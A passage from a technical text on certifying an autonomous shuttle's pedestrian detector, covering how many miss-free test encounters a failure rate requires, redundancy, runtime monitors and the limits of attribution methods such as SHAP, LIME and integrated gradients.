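- **Solution Sn1, under G2:** a report of 150,000 encounters without a miss. *Side claim:* the encounters are independent and representative of the route.
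- **Solution Sn2, under G3:** a report on what the radar did when the detector missed someone.

The assumptions in this argument can matter more than the test result. If the assessor watches the route and counts ten pedestrians an hour in the shuttle's path instead of one, A1 is false. The detector must then miss no more than 2 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, and a test with no misses in 150,000 encounters is no longer enough.

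The report in Sn1 also needs a definition of a miss. Each approach to a person counts as one encounter, and an encounter is a miss if the network returns no box in time for the shuttle to stop.

### How many encounters without a miss

Suppose the detector misses a proportion *p* of encounters. If the encounters are independent, the probability that it gets through *n* of them without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same binomial model for conventional programs. For 95% confidence, a detector that only just reaches the unacceptable rate *p* must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

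(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the answer is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

If the applicant allows one miss, the probability of passing also includes the cases with exactly one miss, so the condition becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05. The answer is then about 4.74 divided by *p*. For the shuttle, this gives:

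| Rate to demonstrate | What it represents | Encounters with no miss | Encounters with one miss | Time for one shuttle at one encounter an hour, no miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | The camera's allowance if the radar missed only 1 in 1,000 of the encounters the camera misses | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | 4 months |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | R2 | about 150,000 | about 237,000 | 17 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | The whole shuttle, tested without dividing the target | about 3 million | about 4.74 million | 340 years |

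The times are for a shuttle that runs day and night. On a test track, staff could arrange an encounter every minute, and 150,000 encounters would then take 2,500 hours.

The applicant has to choose how many misses to allow before testing starts. Suppose it plans for 3,000 encounters without a miss, sees one miss, and then continues to 4,740 under the rule that allows one miss. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 then has two opportunities to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

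A test that allows no misses will also often fail good detectors. A detector that misses 1 in 100,000 people has half the miss rate R2 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 150,000 encounters without a miss. Applicants who expect to meet the limit narrowly should plan a longer test that allows several misses. Otherwise they will probably fail and be tempted to repeat the test until they pass.

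### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that encounters are *independent*. If the applicant films 300 employees ten times each in the same clothes and light, the detector will probably find or miss each person all ten times. The 3,000 encounters then provide little more information than 300 would, and 300 support a miss rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. An assessor should ask how many different people, days and places the test covered.

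Test encounters must also be representative. In the earlier illustrative figures, the detector misses about 6 in 10,000 people over a normal working year, but only 1 in 10,000 when the sun is high. A test run only at midday would therefore measure about a sixth of the true rate, and adding more midday encounters would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that nobody can perfectly describe the distribution of inputs to a system as complex as an automated vehicle. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation that depends on how often the test included the conditions that trigger failures. Staged encounters make the approximation worse, because staff who know that a shuttle is coming don't behave like people looking at their phones.

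The model must also be frozen, because the result applies only to the version tested. If the detector misses someone and the engineers retrain it, the new network may find that person but miss others the old one found, so the count restarts from zero. Lee and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an outside supplier updates a model without telling the organisation that uses it, so the version in the safety case may no longer be the one in service.

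Engineers of conventional software have tried to avoid the restart by using reliability growth models, which predict a repaired program's failure rate from its history of failures and repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as engineers removed bugs. The two extrapolated that reaching the rate needed for a critical flight system would have required removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Such a model is even harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining can change far more than the behaviour engineers wanted to repair.

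### Why testing alone is not enough

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. The only exception they found to these long test times was a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than it operates.

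Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to the same conclusion. They also found that combining tests with other evidence, such as signs of good engineering practice, raises the level of reliability one can justify, but not by enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest integrity level, yet acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate in this way.

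Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour. The shuttle's target of 10⁻⁶ is less strict, so testing would be slow and expensive but not hopeless, particularly if the applicant can replay recorded encounters. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is practical only in some cases, so standards are unlikely to require it. An assessor who only checks compliance with a standard may therefore never ask for a failure rate that the applicant could have measured.

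### What redundancy saves

Dividing the target between two channels means that testing the detector against R2 takes 150,000 encounters instead of 3 million, but R3 also needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the radar misses no more than 1 in 20 of the people the detector misses, the applicant needs 59 encounters in which the detector misses someone, and the radar must work in all of them. A detector that only just meets R2 produces 59 misses in about 2.95 million encounters, so the applicant needs nearly as many encounters as before the target was divided.

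Butler and Finelli prove a similar point for redundant programs. Suppose that three programs vote once a second and each is wrong once in a million votes. If they fail independently, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻², and showing that the programs rarely fail together takes as much testing as the whole system would. Independence is often a bad assumption. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. Over a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

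Redundancy saves testing only if deliberate trials, such as the one with dirty water, produce the detector's misses faster than normal service would.

A different approach, by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, pairs a complicated channel with one so simple that it may contain no faults at all. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, this gives a formula that any engineer can calculate, which essentially multiplies the complicated channel's failure rate by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The shuttle's radar program might qualify as the simple channel, since it is only a few lines long and engineers can check all of it, but the radar sensor doesn't, because checking the program can't strengthen a weak echo.

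### Using earlier evidence

The probability that the detector meets R2 depends on both the test results and what the assessor had reason to believe before the test. A result at 95% confidence therefore does not mean that this probability is 95%. Bayesian statistics makes the assessor's prior belief explicit and updates it with the results.

In a simple version, the assessor counts earlier evidence as *b* encounters without a miss. The probability that the true miss rate is above *p* is (1 − *p*)ᵇ before the test and (1 − *p*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ after *n* further encounters without a miss. For R2, *b* and *n* must add up to about 150,000. Suppose the same network has already completed 100,000 suitable encounters at another business park without missing anyone. If the assessor gives them full credit, the applicant needs only 50,000 more. If the assessor gives them half credit because the camera there was mounted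 higher, the applicant needs 100,000 more.

The formula does not determine how much credit to give. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of such cases, because people can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true. The applicant should therefore record the value of *b* and the reasons for it before the new test, and the assessor should recalculate the result with a much lower value. If approval depends on the applicant's higher value, it depends mainly on evidence from the other site. A well-run training process also justifies some confidence, but it is hard to say how many encounters it should count as.

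### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks, while a system is running, whether the conditions assumed in the safety case still hold, and triggers a safe response if they don't. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include a monitor with three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the shuttle, an environmental guard could read the light sensor and rain gauge and stop the service outside the ODD. A health guard could detect that no new picture has arrived for 0.2 seconds, as R5 requires. A behaviour guard could slow the shuttle if a person's box suddenly disappears in the middle of the road.

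Burton adds other checks that run during operation, including a filter for unfamiliar pictures, like the one in the runway system. Paterson and colleagues also want the wider system to be able to recover, for example by switching to another component or mode. For the shuttle, this could mean continuing at 8 km/h on radar alone.

An environmental guard can reduce the demand on the detector by keeping the shuttle out of conditions in which the detector performs badly. Suppose a guard recognises low sun in 95% of the encounters where it occurs and stops the shuttle in time. With the earlier figures, the detector's miss rate falls from about 6 in 10,000 to about 1.3 in 10,000. That is still about six times what R2 allows, and the assessor needs evidence for the 95%. The detector's test can leave out encounters that the guard prevents, but it must include those that the guard lets through. The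 applicant should also count the guard's false alarms, because operators may switch off a guard that keeps stopping the shuttle for no reason.

A behaviour guard that checks only the boxes the network returns can notice when one disappears, but it can't react to a child for whom the network never returned a box. The applicant therefore can't use it to justify a higher limit for misses of that kind.

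## Input attributions and how reliable they are

A test of 150,000 encounters shows how often the shuttle's detector misses people, but not what the detector responds to in the pictures, such as the painted stripes of a crossing. To help find that out, applicants offer input attributions, which are scores for single pixels or patches of pixels.

Attribution scores can explain only a single output number, which is awkward for a detector. When the network returns a box, the natural choice is its confidence that the box contains a person. When it misses a child, there is no box, so someone has to choose another number, such as the low confidence the network gave to the place where the child stood. The scores depend most on this choice when the network misses someone, and those cases matter most for safety.

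### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payment among people who earned it together. Each person's share is the amount they add on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the group could form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this rule to models and call the method SHAP. The inputs take the place of the people, and the output takes the place of the payment:

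φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this picture and the average output. A picture with *n* patches has 2ⁿ sets of patches, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

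Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that express an output as a sum of input scores, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions. One is that an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. However, the proof assumes a definition of v(S), the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. A neural network can't run with half its pixels missing, so software has to fill the gaps. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over the cases that match the known inputs. Because this is hard to compute, they approximate it by filling the gaps as though the missing inputs were independent of the known ones.

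### One model with two sets of scores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows that these two ways of filling the gaps can give different scores. Its example is a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both inputs are 0 half of the time and both are 1 the other half. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so the scores for the two inputs must add up to the difference, 0.5.

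| Known inputs | v, filling the gap independently | v, conditioning on the known input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. Independent filling then sets x₁ to 0 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. Conditioning uses the fact that x₁ always equals x₂, so the output must be 1.

Two inputs can join in two orders. With independent filling, the scores are:

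φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

φ₂ = ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

With conditioning, they are:

φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

φ₂ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

Both calculations explain the same output of the same model, and neither contains a mistake. Independent filling shows which inputs the model uses, while conditioning shows which inputs help a person predict the output. Those include x₂, even though the model ignores it.

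On the shuttle, conditioning could hide a dangerous fault. Suppose x₁ stands for painted stripes and x₂ for a person, and every training picture contains both or neither. A network trained on these pictures might respond only to the stripes. Conditioning would still give the person half the credit, and an assessor might conclude that the network detects people. Independent filling would correctly give the person no credit, but calculating that score requires running the network on a picture of a person without stripes. This does no harm when the model is f = x₁, but a neural network may behave oddly on a picture unlike any in its training data.

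Janzing and colleagues argue for independent filling because changing an input to a program is an intervention on the program, however the inputs are related in the outside world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) raises the concern that independent filling can produce wrong explanations when inputs are highly correlated, and proposes a rule that uses knowledge of which inputs cause which. An assessor usually wants to know what the network uses, so independent filling seems the better default. But an applicant who reports Shapley values without stating the filling rule omits information that can change the conclusion.

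### LIME, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains one output by imitating the model near one input. For a picture, it marks out patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the network on each copy, then fits a short linear formula that predicts the output from the list of visible patches. The weight of a patch in this formula is its score. LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

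Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of its visible patches, and f(z) is the network's output for it. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises long formulas.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that some behaviour can't be explained by highlighting patches of an image. If a model labels brown-tinted photographs "retro", it responds to the tint of the whole picture. A similar problem arises if the shuttle's detector misses people because the whole picture is dark.

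Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the network. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain why the gradient alone isn't enough. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is 0, although the input is the only reason that the output isn't 0. They therefore choose a baseline x′, such as a black picture, and add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the real picture:

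IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline.

With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for a completely black pixel, so the pixel scores zero whatever the network does with it. A pedestrian in black clothes could therefore almost vanish from the shuttle's attribution map. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the black picture as a natural baseline. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for pictures and prefer a blurred or average one. They also cite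 work in which changing the baseline could reverse the sign of most scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues also offered a uniqueness proof for integrated gradients, like the one for Shapley values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it supplies four sets of conditions that do single out the method. SHAP and integrated gradients can both be unique because each proof starts from different conditions. An applicant therefore can't use such a proof to show that a method suits the shuttle.

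*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the picture as a coarse grid of patterns. It uses gradients to weight each pattern by how strongly the output depends on it, then adds up the weighted patterns and stretches the resulting map over the picture. The map is easy to read but blurred. If the grid has 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers about 2% of the picture, and a child 12 metres away may fill less than one. The assessor then can't tell from the map whether the network responded to the child or to the kerb.

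### Shortcuts that people have found with attributions

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the National Academies' example of snow as evidence for a bear. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The ten included a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky.

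| | Before seeing the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group, so some students may have improved just by looking at the pictures again. Every student also saw a bad classifier, so the result can't show whether explanations would make people distrust a good one.

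Ribeiro and colleagues' work on text is stronger evidence, because nobody had planted the shortcut. A classifier trained to distinguish Christian from atheist newsgroup posts correctly labeled about 94% of held-out test posts. LIME's explanations gave high scores to words such as "Posting", a word from the message headers that appeared in 22% of the training posts. Of those posts, 99% were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time, which is close to chance.

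The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many of these misleading words. It was less accurate than the first on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the wrong classifier. Online workers who compared the explanations were good at picking the better classifier. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning deleted words that looked irrelevant. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes per classifier and improved accuracy on the web pages.

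A shorter paper, also called *Grad-CAM* (2016), reports that untrained people could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by their maps, even when both made the same predictions. An assessor has a similar job, since two versions of the shuttle's detector might both pass a test while one relies on the stripes.

These experiments are ten years old and their networks are obsolete, but they still show how attributions help. A person sees a cue that shouldn't matter, then looks for data without it. The web pages confirmed the suspicion about the newsgroup classifier, which the explanations alone couldn't have done. The approach also needs a cue that people recognise. Anyone can see that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, but a faint texture in the camera's picture might mean nothing to the person reading the attribution map.

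### Measuring fidelity

In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) favour using explanation methods in certification because they help people audit automated systems. They also warn that not every attribution map is a true explanation, and that some create a false sense of understanding. A map that neatly outlines a pedestrian is reassuring partly because people expect the outline to matter. An assessor therefore needs a measure of fidelity that doesn't depend on whether the map looks sensible.

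Most measures change the inputs that the explanation marks as important and record what happens to the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of them, sufficiency, keeps only the marked inputs and favours explanations for which the output hardly changes. Another, comprehensiveness, removes the marked inputs and favours a large change. Suppose the shuttle's detector gives these illustrative confidences:

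| Parts of the picture left visible | Confidence that a person is present |
|---|---|
| Head, legs and stripes | 1.0 |
| Head only | 0.6 |
| Legs only | 0.2 |
| Legs and stripes | 0.9 |
| Head and stripes | 0.6 |

One explanation marks the head and another marks the legs. Keeping only the head lowers the model's confidence by 0.4, and keeping only the legs lowers it by 0.8, so the head is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing the head lowers confidence by 0.1, and removing the legs lowers it by 0.4, so the legs are the better explanation by comprehensiveness. An applicant who is allowed to choose the measure after seeing the results can make either explanation look better.

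These measures also share a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues noticed in 2017. Blanking out a picture's important pixels may make it unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the network's confidence. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) reported a likely case in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. Confidence dropped steeply when they blanked out the pixels that two gradient methods had marked using the network's last layer, yet the maps these methods produced were close to chance at pointing to the right object. The maps formed grid-like patterns, and blanking out a grid apparently disrupts the network wherever the object is.

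*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem by defining fidelity with two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the inputs. The second, validity, is that training prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. The paper concerns language models, but the second condition would also be useful for the shuttle. If the maker included pictures with greyed-out patches in the training data, greying out a patch later would be a fairer test.

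Even well-known attribution methods can give scores that agree poorly with measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the scores of 116 features inside a language model with the measured effect of changing each one. In the part of the study that used a linear model, scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a rank correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effect. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) Their correlation with the direction of the effect was near zero, compared with 0.41 for the linear model's own weights. Results for a language model may not carry over to a camera network, but an applicant who claims that stripes *raise* the detector's confidence should have evidence besides a positive score.

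### Randomised weights and concealed bias

A map can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks for this. In one, the engineer replaces the trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. A detector with random weights can't detect pedestrians, so its map should look quite different. If the pedestrian's outline is still there, the method was probably tracing edges in the picture.

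Sarpong and Commey recommend these checks for every method that explains image models. Their example of a method that fails is guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals as it works back through the network. An assessor can use the checks to reject a method but not to approve one, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. The result can also depend on how the engineer displays the map. If the display ignores whether scores are positive or negative, two maps may look alike although many scores have changed sign. The assessor should therefore ask for a comparison of the scores themselves.

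The randomisation check assumes that the applicant is honest but may have chosen a bad method. Slack and colleagues studied deliberate concealment and showed that a model can discriminate against people in real cases while LIME and SHAP produce explanations that contain no sign of it. Sarpong and Commey trace this weakness to the unrealistic inputs on which both methods run the model, and suggest using only realistic ones. A folder of harmless-looking maps therefore can't show that the shuttle's network has no shortcut. The assessor also has to test the network on real pictures, and should choose some of them.

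### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can score the same inputs differently even when both are implemented correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where the first number is always the smaller, so it gives the first number a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

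Attribution methods also often disagree in practice. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. An applicant who computed all six could submit whichever explanation looked best.

Sarpong and Commey respond that much of this disagreement is expected, because the methods calculate different quantities. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the input in the same way, and use the same baseline and rule for missing inputs, then rerunning each method with more samples to see how much of the difference comes from estimation error. It makes sense to call the methods contradictory only after these checks. This is good advice for researchers, but an assessor still has to decide which quantity matters for the shuttle, which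 the checks can't determine.

Two runs of the same method on the same picture can also produce different rankings, because LIME greys out patches at random and SHAP software usually samples its sets. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) treats each score as a range of possible values and works out how far down the ranking the order remains reliable.

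More samples don't help when the instability comes from training. Suppose stripes and kerb stones always appear together in the shuttle's training pictures. One training run might produce a network that relies on the stripes, while another, from a different random start, might produce one that relies on the kerb. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a mathematical paper, concludes that when inputs are correlated like this, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete (placing every input in order) all at once. Averaging the scores over many trained networks restores stability, but the stripes and the kerb then rank equally. Certification should not rely on the average, because only one of those networks will drive the shuttle. The applicant should explain that network and repeat the work whenever it is retrained.

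### When scores are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger negative result about using attribution scores to infer how a model would respond to a change in an input. Such inferences include whether the output would rise or fall, and whether the input matters at all.

The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. The result also requires that the baseline include values outside the small range of changes the user is asking about, and that the type of model be flexible enough to vary freely outside that range. Ordinary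 neural networks are flexible enough.

Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Under these conditions, every rule that relies on the scores alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

in the worst case over all such models. A coin toss achieves exactly this, with ½ for each.

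Suppose, for example, that the detector's confidence depends only on brightness, and is 0.2 for the baseline and 0.8 for the picture. Completeness then requires the score for brightness to be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The score is the same whether confidence is rising or falling at that brightness, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether a brighter lamp would help. The same problem occurs with more inputs, though it is harder to see, because the model's behaviour near the baseline affects every score.

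The theorem covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small networks on five datasets of tables and three of pictures. They trained ten networks on each dataset, computed the scores for 20 examples, and compared what the scores suggested with what happened when they changed an input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on pictures. The picture tests used single pixels, whereas an assessor reads a map by regions, so these tests are weaker evidence about whether a map can point to the stripes.

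The theorem doesn't rule out every use of these methods. They all work for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Sarpong and Commey think such failures occur when people use a method to answer a question it was never designed for. That is fair, but an assessor most wants to know what would happen if the stripes weren't there.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly, by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose that a network's output can't change faster than its input, and the user wants to know whether changing one input by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. With *n* random trials and no false alarms, the chance of finding such an effect is

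1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five trials give a chance of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. Nobody could search all the pixels of a camera picture this way, but an assessor who already suspects the stripes doesn't have to, because removing them is a single change. The guarantee is hard to claim for the shuttle, since it requires a known limit on how sharply the network's output can change.

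### Certified attributions

Researchers have shown since the late 2010s that imperceptible changes to a picture can also make its attribution map show almost anything someone wants, without altering the network's answer. Earlier guarantees against this covered only the similarity of two whole maps, but in 2025 Anani and colleagues introduced a certificate for each pixel.

The procedure makes 100 copies of the picture, adds a little random noise to each, and computes a map for every copy. In each map, it marks a fixed share of the pixels, say the top 30%, as important and the rest as unimportant. If a pixel gets the same mark in clearly more than 75% of the copies, the procedure certifies that mark; otherwise, it leaves the pixel grey. A theorem guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that changing the picture by less than a certain amount would not reverse a certified mark. The guarantee covers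 this combined map, not the map of the original picture.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers. When they computed the maps for single pixels, integrated gradients and several other gradient methods received almost no certificates. The two best methods overall were RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and averages the results, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by rules that keep the total constant.

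To test whether certified pixels were in the right place, the researchers joined four pictures of different objects into one and counted how many of the pixels certified as important for one object fell in that object's quarter. Two gradient methods that had earned many certificates at the last layer did no better than chance on this test, so a map can be stable and still highlight the wrong pixels.

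The certificates also cover only small changes. In most of the tests, the square root of the sum of the squared changes could be at most 0.10. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each can change by about 0.00026, a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital picture. Such a certificate protects against someone tampering with the map, but it doesn't guarantee that the map would stay the same in drizzle or if the pedestrian wore a different coat. The tests also used pictures that two of the networks had classified with high confidence, whereas an assessor of the shuttle would most want maps for the people it nearly failed to detect.

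### Checks an assessor can demand

The applicant should write down its method before computing any maps, so that it can't pick the combination of settings that looks best. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist that covers most of what an assessor needs, including the output that the scores explain, what counts as one input, the baseline, the rule for missing inputs, and how the display turns scores into colours. The assessor can then ask for the same maps with a second reasonable baseline, such as a blurred picture instead of an average one, and treat any conclusion that changes as unproven.

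Methods that involve chance need repeat runs. Suppose the applicant runs LIME 20 times on one picture with different random seeds. If the stripes are always among the top three patches, but a parked van ranks anywhere from fourth to eleventh, the applicant can discuss the stripes in the file and should leave out the van. The applicant should report the results of every run and the number of samples used in each.

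The randomisation check should use the shuttle's own detector, because an attribution method may behave differently on another design. The applicant should set the largest acceptable similarity between the two maps in advance and report the measured similarity for a few hundred pictures, since a single example proves very little.

The most informative check is to train a model to rely on a known feature and see whether the attribution method finds it. The applicant's engineers could paste a small orange square beside half of the people in a set of pictures, label only those people, and train a copy of the detector on the result. This copy should learn to return a box only when a square is present. The engineers would confirm this by removing the squares and counting the boxes that disappear. They would then train a second copy on pictures with squares in random places and ordinary labels,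 and confirm that the squares make no difference to its output. A good method marks the square as important for the first copy but not for the second.

Suppose the method marks the square in 92 of 100 pictures for the first copy and in 30 of 100 for the second (illustrative figures). It rarely misses a planted cause, but it also marks an irrelevant object nearly a third of the time. If it marks the stripes for the real detector, the assessor has only a reason to investigate. Sarpong and Commey add that the planted cause has to match the suspected problem. A method that finds an orange square may still miss a cause spread over the whole picture, such as poor light.

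If the method passes and its maps highlight the stripes, the engineers can edit the stripes out of several hundred test pictures and count the boxes that disappear. The editing itself may cause errors unrelated to the missing stripes, so the assessor should also run the kerbside trial for DI-7, with real people beside the crossing and away from it.

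## Matching each kind of evidence to the claim it can support

The shuttle's file now holds a design record, a hazard analysis, test reports and attribution maps. Nobody can rank these in general, because they support different claims. A test can measure how often the detector finds people lying down, but it can't establish whether the shuttle should stop for them.

Six claims cover most of what the applicant must show: the purpose is right, the analysis covers the hazards, the data are adequate, the network relies on sensible features, failures are rare enough, and the engineers can explain a particular failure.

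### The purpose and the hazards

Judging whether the purpose is right means judging what people need. The design record is the main evidence, and the assessor compares it with the law and with what people on the business park want. Hazard analysis can expose an omission, as the analysis of the "move off" command did when it identified the child in front of the bumper. Tests measure the detector against the record, so they miss whatever the record leaves out. Attributions don't help. In the Tempe crash, they could at most have identified the sensor data that made the software choose "bicycle", not the missing rule for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

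For the hazards, the analysis itself is the main evidence, and it can include faults that nobody has yet seen in the network. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version of FMEA that links each way an AI system can fail, such as shortcut learning, to its causes, to the signals that would reveal it, and to controls. It also covers organisational problems, such as weak control over changes, which nobody would find by studying weights. For the shuttle, an entry might give reliance on crossing stripes as the failure, too few training pictures taken away from crossings as the cause, a lower detection rate there as the signal, and more of those pictures as the control. The entry shows that somebody should look for this fault, but it doesn't establish that the network has it.

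Attributions can help identify hazards to add to the list. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes using them this way in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it, already require a hazard log and a safety case. Gigiu would add explanations to these existing documents at five points, from hazard identification to monitoring after release. In a simulated example, SHAP scores combined over many patients suggest that a sepsis warning system relies too much on age and white blood cell count, and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The team logs the danger that the system will miss patients with unusual symptoms, then adds data and retrains the system.

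This is a sensible use of attributions, since a misleading score leads only to some extra investigation. The next step in the example is weaker, because the main evidence that retraining worked is a more balanced set of SHAP scores, together with LIME explanations that match medical expectations. Counting the patients with unusual symptoms whom the new version misses would directly measure what matters. Gigiu describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", but also as "core safety evidence", and has not yet tried the scheme in a working hospital.

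### The data

The design record gives the source of the training pictures, and the hazard analysis identifies the conditions they must cover. ISO/PAS 8800 connects the two. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the standard sets out a dataset lifecycle in which developers look for gaps that could affect safety and propose countermeasures. If the shuttle's hazard analysis lists low sun, the assessor can count the pictures taken in low sun. Tests in low sun are needed to show whether 500 of them are enough, just as tests at night revealed the runway networks' large errors.

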